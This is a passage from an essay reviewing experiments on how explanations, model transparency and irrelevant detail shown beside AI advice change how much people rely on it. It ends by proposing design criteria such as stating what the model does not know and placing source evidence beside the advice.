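Extra information can also lead people to follow good advice less. In an experiment by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, 509 people forecast the demand for ten products. They saw ten periods of past demand for each product, made a forecast, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

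$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{initial forecast} - \text{final forecast}}{\text{initial forecast} - \text{algorithm's forecast}}$$

Someone who first forecasts 600 units, sees advice of 500 and settles on 550 has a weight on advice of 0.5, or 50%. A weight of 0% means she ignored the advice, and 100% means she adopted it completely.

All participants received the same numbers as advice. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced them. Another learned that it had averaged the last ten periods, which was the best available method for these products. A third received an explanation of a neural network that produced the same forecasts.

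| What participants learned | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the method | 49.3% | 111.2 units |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 135.0 units |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 106.8 units |

Both changes in weight were statistically significant. The explanation of the simple method also made people's forecasts significantly worse, while the small improvement with the neural network could be due to chance. The algorithm's average error was 66.2 units, so all three groups would have done better by following it more closely.

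Learning that the method was a simple average gave participants a sensible reason to doubt it, because they didn't know that demand was fluctuating around a constant level. An average is a poor forecast for a product whose sales are growing. Their doubt was mistaken here, but it doesn't show that people reject simple methods out of snobbery.

*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the research, reports a second experiment that removed this reason. The researchers told participants that demand had no trend and replaced the neural network with a regression that tests for one. All three groups then gave the advice similar weight. This fits the idea that people in the first experiment were responding to a real uncertainty, although participants may also have found a regression less impressive than a neural network.

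In both experiments, people who thought the method too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, while people who thought it too complex did not. The researchers conclude that the weight people give advice depends on whether the method seems appropriate, not on how complex it is. However, they asked participants for their views of the method after the final forecasts, so some people may have ignored the advice first and then called the method too simple to justify their choice.

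These experiments show that a true explanation can cause underreliance on good advice. They are weaker evidence about *irrelevant* explanations, because the method mattered to anyone unsure about the trend. A display designed to prevent overreliance could do harm in the same way, by drawing attention to a limitation that doesn't affect the case at hand.

### Longer explanations

A language model can produce a long explanation as easily as a short one, and readers may take length as a sign of quality. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right. Some answers came with a long explanation (median 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a sentence of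 about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the sentence. To test whether the extra text helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence, and the data gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

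Both scores are low partly because of how the experiment worked. The researchers had the models sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure regardless of their real confidence, so the wording did not indicate accuracy. But other participants, who read the models' ordinary explanations, did only slightly better, at 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the ordinary explanations mostly failed to convey.

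The long explanations had more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the reasons. When they overruled the model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An expert might have found mistakes in a long explanation that would not have been visible in a short one.

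The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, released between 2022 and 2024 and now several generations old. The researchers chose questions covering a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. If a newer model is right far more often, readers' extra confidence in its answers may be justified on average, but it doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

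Some newer systems show users a reasoning trace, the text a model generates while working towards an answer, or a summary of it. A trace can be much longer than any explanation in this experiment, but we can't assume it would have the same effect. For the exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues had each model choose an answer and then explain it, whereas a trace comes before the final answer and may include abandoned attempts, contradictions or signs of doubt. A careful reader could use these to catch a mistake, but someone who scrolls past several pages may notice only the trace's length.

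### Showing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on surplus detail. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Only some participants could see these numbers, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

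In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had evidently understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its workings. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were.

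The last apartment was fictional, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see how the model calculated the price stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

This result complicates any attempt to sort displays by the relevance of their content. The figure for bathrooms was true and was exactly what a user needed to explain the error. It was also the best reason to doubt the prediction, yet showing people the table of numbers that contained it made them less likely to doubt it.

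Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model's workings had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. In the third, participants had estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. Both results fit the suspicion, although the result from the third experiment depends on a comparison between separate experiments.

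The amount of detail seems to have mattered too. In the first two experiments, people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were worst at anticipating its predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the results of their planned tests.

The harm also depended on how strange the case was. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showing the model's workings made no significant difference to how closely people followed it, though people who saw the workings gave estimates further from the actual price. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have spotted the third bathroom immediately. But the samples were large and the main result appeared more than once, so this is stronger evidence than the bar-exam study provides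 that accurate detail can hide a model's mistakes.

### Users may still want the detail

Removing accurate detail may disappoint users. In Anik and Bunt (2026), *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, 32 people assessed AI systems using descriptions of the systems' training data, which covered matters like how it was collected, what it contained and what it was suitable for. Participants preferred detailed descriptions to summaries, even though the detailed ones took more mental effort. They also reported trusting and understanding the systems more when the descriptions were detailed.

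Hiding the detail until people asked for it did not reliably reduce the effort. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it.

Anik and Bunt are more cautious in a workshop paper about the same experiment, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026). Participants used the descriptions in imagined scenarios and made no consequential decisions. They rated their own understanding, and the researchers also tried to measure it objectively by scoring participants' criticisms of the systems, but this was a limited check. Anik and Bunt warn that participants may have thought they understood more than they did. Some had read only parts of the detailed descriptions.

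Mental effort was moderate, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there is little reason to think the detail overwhelmed anyone. The detail may also have been more relevant than the detail in the bar-exam study. A person assessing a whole system has good reason to ask who is missing from its training data, but a doctor with one patient may not have time to find out.

People's preference for information is a reason to make it available to them, perhaps in the separate record an institution keeps for accountability, but it is a poor test of whether the information belongs beside the advice. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, the participants who saw the fullest display were the most satisfied with the explanation, scoring 34.2 compared with 26.4 for the other two groups, even though the model they were looking at failed every Black man.

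Haubitz and colleagues found the same gap between preferences and decisions in a class of operations management students. Of 450 students who answered a survey, 94.9% said they would want to know how an algorithm worked if it gave them advice. In the same class, 541 students then chose spare parts for bicycle repairs, with advice that was optimal for every problem. Those who received no explanation adopted the advice in full about 77% of the time, compared with about 69% for those who learned how the algorithm worked.

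## Why irrelevant content changes reliance

Irrelevant content has varied effects. Random highlights led people to follow an AI more often, reasons based on random song lyrics led people to follow one less often, and a template sentence made no measurable difference to pupils' trust. Gullibility alone therefore doesn't explain the results. There are at least four possible causes. People may assume that whatever they are told is relevant. They may give strong evidence less weight when it comes with weak evidence. They may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Or they may spend time reading the explanation that they would otherwise have spent on the case.

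### The presumption of relevance

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people understand each other by assuming that speakers follow certain rules. One of these, the maxim of relation, is to be relevant. If you ask a colleague whether a meeting will finish on time and she answers "The director is chairing it", you assume that this bears on your question and work out how. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later built a theory of communication on relevance, in which a speaker, by addressing you, leads you to expect something worth the effort of understanding. Igou argues in *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information* that such rules guide people's decisions about whether and how to use the information they receive.

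Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, have turned this idea into a formal model. The listener faces a decision, and an explanation is good to the extent that it improves his expected payoff compared with hearing nothing. A cooperative speaker, who knows the truth, works out how he would act after each thing she could truthfully tell him. She picks the message that would leave him best off, allowing for the effort of producing and understanding it. The listener knows that she chooses in this way, so he learns from her choice as well as from her words:

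$$P_L(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \times P_S(m \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible situation, $m$ is the message, $P_L$ is the listener's belief after hearing it, and $P_S(m \mid w)$ is the probability that the speaker would choose that message in that situation.

In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that this matters too. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross, because he wants to know whether to apologise for both. She answers, "Because you were late." Taken literally, her answer adds nothing to what he knows, since it is true either way. But if the birthday had mattered, a helpful Alice would have mentioned it. $P_S$ is therefore 1 if only the lateness matters and 0 if the birthday does too, and Bob's confidence that he needn't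 mention the birthday rises from 50% to 100%.

An empty explanation beside AI advice could affect a user in the same way. She may assume that someone chose the sentence for this case and would not have done so unless it supported the advice. The formula also shows why she would be wrong. If the software prints the sentence in every case, $P_S(m \mid w)$ is the same in every situation, so it cancels out and her beliefs should not change.

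The same assumption can make accurate information misleading, even if the designer does not intend it. The display in the bar-exam study, for example, listed grades that the model did not use. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, call it "inadvertent paltering" when a speaker breaks the norms of communication and so misleads people without wanting to or realising it.

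Another of Harding's examples illustrates how much harm a true explanation can do. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch causes fires, only drought does, both are needed, or either is enough. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if only drought causes fires and −1 otherwise.

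With these payoffs, a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof whatever Alice told him. But the model also covers people who choose less reliably and are more likely to pick the better option when its advantage is larger. If we set the parameter for Bob's rationality to 1 and have him take Alice literally, he replaces the roof 62% of the time when he hears nothing, 73% when she blames the thatch and 58% when she blames the drought. Both answers are true and each rules out one of the four possibilities, but Bob does worse when she blames the drought than when she says nothing.

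This model describes conversation between people, and the speaker in these examples is well informed and wants to help. It is unclear how far people treat software as such a speaker, though they might credit its designer with the same intentions. If they do, the effect of irrelevant content should depend on whether they believe someone selected it, and should disappear once they learn that it came from a template or a random process. People who look for the relevance and can't find any might reasonably think less of the speaker, which would explain why some worthless explanations put people off.

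### Dilution

In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. People told that a student studied 31 hours a week predicted high grades, and those told 3 hours predicted low ones. When they also learned an irrelevant fact, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved closer to the average. The researchers explained this by similarity. A student who hardly studies resembles our picture of someone with poor grades, and learning that he also plays tennis and keeps plants weakens the resemblance.

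Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment, but they assured some of their undergraduate participants that their answers were confidential and told others to expect a recorded interview about how they had formed their impressions. The table gives the average distance between the predicted grade and 3.0, the grade that participants were told to give if they had no useful information.

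| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential answers | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expected to be interviewed | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Participants who expected an interview diluted their predictions far more. Without the irrelevant facts, their predictions were as extreme as the other group's, and with further good reasons they were more extreme, so caution alone doesn't explain the dilution. Their written thoughts suggest that they tried too hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality and so of poor grades, and another took his occasional sport as a sign of energy and so of good grades. The same pattern appeared when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Each condition of each task had only ten people, but finding the same pattern in both tasks makes the result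 more credible.

Dilution is often mentioned alongside placebic explanations, but it predicts that people will give less weight to good evidence, which can raise or lower reliance. Suppose a pneumonia heatmap lies mostly over the collarbone. Three lines about the scanner would dilute this warning, and the doctor would follow wrong advice more often. If the heatmap instead highlighted a convincing shadow in the lung, the same three lines would dilute the reassurance, and she would follow right advice less often. Dilution should therefore reduce selective reliance, but it does not easily explain why random heatmaps led people to follow an AI more often overall.

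Listing minor side effects can dilute a drug advertisement's warning about serious ones. Sivanathan and Hakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution*, studied television-style advertisements that list a drug's side effects. According to Fierce Pharma's *Opposite (side) effect?*, people found drugs more attractive when they heard the full list of risks than when they heard only the serious ones, in studies that together polled more than 3,000 US consumers. A minor side effect is strictly relevant, since it is one more reason not to take the drug, but people seem to have averaged the risks when they should have added them up. An AI system that lists every limitation of its model beside the one that matters could similarly make users less worried.

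Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that the effect of useless details depends on whether they fit people's picture of the category. Details typical of a lazy student can make predictions *more* extreme instead of diluting them, even if the details have no predictive value of their own. This might be the closest that dilution research comes to explaining a rise in trust. An irrelevant chart could strengthen a doctor's belief in a diagnosis if it looks like something a good diagnosis would include.

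Researchers disagree about whether dilution is a bias or a sensible response to an odd conversation. Perhaps participants assume that an experimenter who mentions plants has a reason to, in which case dilution is just the presumption of relevance again. In support of this, Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found no dilution when they gave participants cause to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. They did this in one case by warning people that some of the information might not be relevant. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support for their conclusion, if any. He also pointed out that dilution occurs in accounting audits, where the auditor may have to assume that the client is trying to deceive her. (Igou defended the conversational account in *Additional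 thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007).)

In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) had witnesses supply the facts so that they would not seem to come from the experimenter. Participants read about a killing in Paris and estimated the probability that the defendant had assaulted the victim. A reliable witness's testimony about the defendant's threats raised the average estimate from 59% to 66%. When an unreliable witness added that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes, the estimate fell only slightly, from 63% to 61%. Dilution thus persisted, although participants may still have assumed that somebody had chosen these witnesses for a reason.

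The dilution might also have occurred because the unreliable witness made the whole case look weaker. In a second study, Madsen and colleagues swapped the witnesses' roles and found no dilution when the reliable one supplied the useless facts. But in that version the unreliable witness gave the testimony about threats, which hadn't raised anyone's estimate, so there was nothing to dilute.

Philip Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Boettger concluded in 1996 that both explanations were partly right. When they made it clear that the facts might not be relevant, people who expected to justify their judgments stopped diluting, but people who didn't expect to justify them continued. The most plausible reading of the evidence so far seems to be that some people dilute because they are trying to be good listeners, and others because they combine evidence carelessly.

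### Explanation as a sign of competence

A user might ignore an explanation's content and still take the system's ability to explain itself as a sign that its advice is right. We often judge people this way, as when a mechanic who talks fluently about the gearbox seems more likely to be right about the brakes. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one trait of a person or thing influences how we judge its other traits.

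The effect can also reduce reliance. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, use "XAI halo effect" for cases in which a bad explanation makes people discard good advice. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers and explanations from a simulated chatbot. Of the 13 right answers, seven came with good explanations and six with explanations that supported the answer but were irrelevant to the puzzle. In one of those six, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word in a list but explained that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers.

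The students solved fewer of the puzzles with irrelevant explanations than of those with relevant ones (p < 0.001), even though the advice was right in both sets. However, the two sets contained different puzzles, so one may have been harder. The students also never received correct advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether an irrelevant explanation was worse than none.

It is also unclear whether a halo caused the errors. The students were not significantly less confident in their answers to the puzzles with irrelevant explanations (p = 0.086), which Cabitza and colleagues take to mean that the students didn't notice anything wrong. But in that case, they had no reason to become wary of the advice. Perhaps they followed the bad reasoning instead. Someone who believes that the list is about colours may well choose a different odd word. That would be an effect of the explanation's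 content rather than of how competent the chatbot seemed.

A well-known parallel outside AI is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), in which Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, half of them with irrelevant neuroscience added. The additions made the explanations more satisfying to lay people and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts, and helped the bad explanations most. The usual interpretation is that the prestige of brain science made poor arguments more convincing, but readers may also have assumed that the neuroscience was included because it mattered. Participants rated explanations and did not make decisions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reliance.

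The competence account predicts that people who come to think a system is capable will also follow it more on later cases that have no explanation. The presumption of relevance does not predict this, because if people only assume that a particular sentence supports a particular piece of advice, the effect should end with that case. An experimenter could test this by explaining only some of an AI's recommendations and measuring how often people follow the others. The pupils who saw empty explanations on the mathematics platform gave it the lowest median rating for competence, which is already some evidence against the simplest form of the competence account.

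### Displaced attention and overload

Irrelevant content may also change reliance without changing what users believe about the advice. A doctor who spends ten seconds reading a paragraph has ten seconds less for the X-ray, unless she spends longer on the whole case. If she misses an error as a result, she will follow wrong advice that she would otherwise have caught, though she may trust the system no more than before.

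In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses to record where sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers, looked as they reviewed a tool's suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off. Each participant accepted or declined twelve suggestions, six of which came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

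| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Share of gaze on the advice panel (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

Both changes in gaze were statistically significant, but the change in acceptance was not (p = 0.73). Confidence barely changed either. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that participants used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking the plan themselves, and compare this to the effect of placebic explanations.

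That goes further than the data. The reasons added text to the advice panel, so some shift in gaze would have happened whatever the text said. The study didn't include a version with irrelevant reasons, which would have shown whether the content mattered. It also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so we don't know whether looking less at the plan led to any mistakes. Three participants didn't notice the reasons. The study is good evidence that explanations compete with the case for attention, but it doesn't show that this changed anyone's reliance.

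The apartment-price experiments provide better evidence that displaced attention matters. Pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the harm of showing the model's workings, which would be hard to explain if people had simply come to trust the model more.

Too much material on the screen may overload people and make them do worse at everything. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with four levels of explanation. In some cases, clinicians with the fullest explanations did notably worse on every measure than those with the least, especially on decision time. Trust fell too, so overload does not account well for cases in which surplus detail makes people more trusting. People may also give up on an explanation when checking it takes too much effort, and then either accept the advice or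 ignore it.

### Where the predictions differ

Any of these causes could operate in the same experiment, and we can't tell which one did from a higher rate of agreement with the AI. But we should expect each to produce different results when something about the user or the situation changes.

| Cause | Users learn that the content is irrelevant | The stakes rise | Users are expert |
|---|---|---|---|
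| Presumption of relevance | Effect disappears | Persists or grows, as people look harder for the point | Shrinks, or turns into distrust |
| Dilution through careless averaging | Persists | Shrinks, if people take more care | Shrinks, if they know what to weigh |
| Sign of competence | Persists in part, since the system still seems capable | Shrinks, as people check the advice itself | Shrinks or reverses |
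| Displaced attention | Disappears if they skip the content | Shrinks, if they have more time | Shrinks, if they know where to look |

Of these, the effect of learning that the content is irrelevant has been studied most, though in research on dilution rather than AI advice. The results conflict. Igou and Bless eliminated dilution with a warning, but Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief in a product's benefits even after they had acknowledged that it was irrelevant. This is hard to explain if the presumption of relevance is the only cause. It also suggests that adding a disclaimer to a cluttered screen may not solve the problem.

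Tetlock and Boettger's interviews come closest to testing higher stakes, and they made dilution worse. This result fits the presumption of relevance better than it fits careless averaging. But participants had to explain themselves to a researcher, which put their pride at stake more than anyone's welfare. The experiments on placebic text, random highlights and the bar-exam model didn't vary the stakes. Hospitals often require doctors to justify departing from a recommendation, so it would be useful to know whether this makes them read more into an irrelevant explanation.

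Some evidence suggests that expertise protects people from irrelevant content. Weisberg's experts resisted the irrelevant neuroscience, and Cabitza and colleagues found that irrelevant explanations harmed weaker students more than stronger ones (p = 0.04). The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers sorted students by their accuracy in the same experiment, so anyone the explanations misled was more likely to end up in the weaker group. Moreover, experts should be less affected under every cause in the table, so finding that they are does little to show which cause is at work. The exceptions are more informative. Auditors show the dilution effect, and clinicians did worse with the fullest explanations, although both groups presumably knew much about which evidence mattered.

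## Choosing content that helps users tell right advice from wrong

Explanations can mislead people even when they give only reasons that concern the case in hand. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 clinical cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time. About half of the students saw only the advice. The rest also saw clinical reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right of the abdomen and a raised white blood cell count.

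| Average points on the correct diagnosis | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| AI wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |

The reasons added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its figures don't all agree. The abstract gives a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6, and the text gives 6.0 and 4.4. Khanna and colleagues report an overall benefit of about 3 points, which fits the larger figures, since the abstract's would give about 2. All the versions show a gain when the AI was right and a loss when it was wrong.

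Seeing reasons moved students towards the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Students whose first diagnosis was right, but who then got wrong advice, ended with 35.7 points on the correct diagnosis if they saw no reasons and 21.3 if they did. Students who started out wrong and got right advice ended with 74.6 points without reasons and 88.4 with them.

If the effects in the table held for other systems, reasons like these would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. Most systems that anyone would deploy are right more often than that, so a rise in average accuracy is poor evidence that users can spot bad advice.

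Gagan Bansal and colleagues had found something similar in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), the source of the product-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. People and the AI were about equally good at the task, so participants could not improve much by copying the AI. Explanations seemed to make them follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Even the explanations that came from human experts changed accuracy by 0.00 on both sets of reviews, according to Guo and colleagues, so the problem was evidently not how well the explanations were written.

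*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found no significant improvement in decisions from adding explanations. It covers 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes, though Guo and colleagues describe these as 370 studies. The number of experiments is a better guide to the amount of evidence, because results from the same experiment aren't independent. Even if the average effect is near zero, some explanations could help and others do harm.

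### Content that looks different when the advice is wrong

Khanna and colleagues suggest a reason for their result. People tend to give richer explanations for right answers than for wrong ones, so the listener gets a clue about whether an answer is right. A language model can write an equally rich explanation for either.

This suggests a criterion for choosing content. To help a user tell right advice from wrong, it should tend to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose that an AI is right in 70% of its disagreements with a doctor, and that it gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and 88% of its wrong ones. After seeing convincing reasons, the doctor should put the chance that the AI is right at

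$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.88} \approx 0.705$$

She has learned almost nothing from the reasons. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with convincing reasons, the same calculation would give an 87.5% chance that the AI's answer is right. If the reasons she saw were unconvincing, the chance would instead be 25%, and she should keep her own answer.

A designer can estimate these percentages before any user sees the display by collecting cases with known answers and comparing the explanations of right and wrong outputs. If experts who don't know the answers can't sort the explanations better than chance, most users probably can't either. A difference that only a computer can detect might still be useful, but the designer would have to show it to users in a visible form, such as a warning.

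### Does the user have to be able to verify the advice?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld propose a stricter rule in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation has to let the user verify the recommendation, and that because few do, explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone. A route drawn through a maze meets this rule, since anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. A chart of the factors in a loan decision doesn't, because the user can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay.

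Guo and colleagues reply that verifiability matters only insofar as an explanation directly reveals the truth. They think the rule overlooks what users can infer from how explanations, predictions and the facts of a case vary together. The earlier pneumonia calculation supports them. When the colour in the heatmap fell outside the lungs, the AI was still right a quarter of the time, so the heatmap did not verify the AI's prediction, but an ideal doctor still benefited from seeing it.

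Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let anyone verify the advice. But the ideal doctor in that calculation knew how often the AI was right when the colour was in the wrong place. A real doctor would have to guess, and might be far off. Someone following a route through a maze needs no such statistic. So verifiable content seems better when it is available. When it isn't, the designer should supply the statistic: "When most of the colour is outside the lungs, this score has been right 25% of the time."

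Designers will often have to choose explanations that help users tell right advice from wrong, because nobody can verify on the day of the decision whether a borrower will repay or a prisoner will reoffend.

### A check that costs less than doing the task

People who can check advice may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the risk of accepting a mistake. They say that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage may be able to read the passage as quickly as the AI's reasons for its answer.

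Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer is worth £1 to you. Accepting its advice without checking it costs you 20p on average. If doing the task yourself takes 30p worth of effort, you will accept the advice. If an explanation lets you catch every mistake with 5p worth of effort, and the correct answer is then obvious, you will check. But if the task itself takes only 5p worth of effort, you would catch the mistakes without the explanation, so it makes no difference.

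Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no notable difference in small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, so the task had to be harder than they thought before the explanation was worth using.

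In further experiments, overreliance fell when the explanation was easier to check and when participants earned more for right answers. One hard-to-check explanation gave the route in words ("left, up, right, up..."), so participants had to trace it themselves. It contained the same information as the highlighted route, so an ideal decision-maker would have used either equally well.

The maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations. The researchers gave every wrong answer a visible flaw, and a route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. A heatmap neither proves that an answer is right nor shows a flaw in every wrong one. Participants also practised with the AI beforehand and found out immediately when it was wrong, which users of real systems often don't. A hospital could provide similar practice and feedback by having doctors work through old cases with known diagnoses,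 including some that the AI got wrong.

### Say what the model doesn't know

A user who has information that the model lacks has a good reason to depart from its advice, but she has to know what the model lacks. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 600 umbrellas and an algorithm forecasts 500. If she expects more because of a festival that the algorithm has no data on, she should probably stay near 600. If she has only looked at the same sales figures the algorithm used, 500 is probably better.

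In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to do neither. In an online experiment with demand forecasts for 20 products, participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. The manager would forecast about 550 in both cases. This habit increased forecasting error by 20% to 61%.

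In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which information the algorithm used (its *features*), even when its inner workings remained hidden, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for what they privately knew, and error fell by 34%. The manager would then start from 500 and estimate how many extra umbrellas the festival would sell.

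A designer has to apply the criterion to the display together with what the user knows. Tested alone, a list of inputs seems to fail, because it looks the same whether the advice is right or wrong. Most of the time the festival is not on, and the line "This forecast does not include local events" gives the manager no reason to change anything. During the festival, she can infer from the same line that the forecast is probably too low.

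Haubitz and colleagues also studied demand forecasts, and their participants did worse when they learned that the algorithm took a simple average. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in other ways, but it makes sense that learning the algorithm's inputs would help users more than learning its method. Users can check whether the festival is among the inputs by reading the list, whereas judging whether an average is a suitable method requires some knowledge of statistics and of how demand behaves.

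The list of information the model lacks should be short and name things users are likely to know. A pneumonia system might display a note that its advice is based on the X-ray but not the patient's temperature, blood tests or history. A list of all the model's inputs would leave the doctor with the difficult task of working out what was missing.

### Put the evidence beside the advice

Source material gives users something to check the advice against. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people without professional training to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two documents beside the verdict. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict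 or do more research.

Participants relied on 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, which is strong selective reliance. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The groups did not differ significantly in reliance or in the gap between reliance on right and wrong verdicts.

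It's tempting to credit the documents, but every group had them. Without a group that had no documents, we can't tell how much they helped, and some of the wrong verdicts may have looked wrong anyway. The experiment does suggest that once people have the evidence, written explanations add little to their ability to judge the advice. Participants themselves reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information. (The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its findings about evidence and trust are not independent support.)

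The documents were also easy to open. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. But explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. 83% of the group without real explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups. Opening fewer documents did no measurable harm here because the explanations quoted or summarised them, and the researchers had edited the explanations for quality. An explanation that misrepresents its source could do more harm if it discourages people from opening that source.

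The certainty figure influenced participants more than it should have. The researchers chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, which made the figure useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants couldn't have known this, and they used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Before showing a percentage, a designer should make sure that outputs with higher percentages are right more often.

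Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and participants wanted to know them. Some looked for clues in the writing instead and considered documents more credible if they contained statistics, although false documents can contain statistics too. A real system should name its sources. It should also show the relevant passage, since a respected source can persuade users even when the document doesn't support the advice.

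### Point to what the user would otherwise miss

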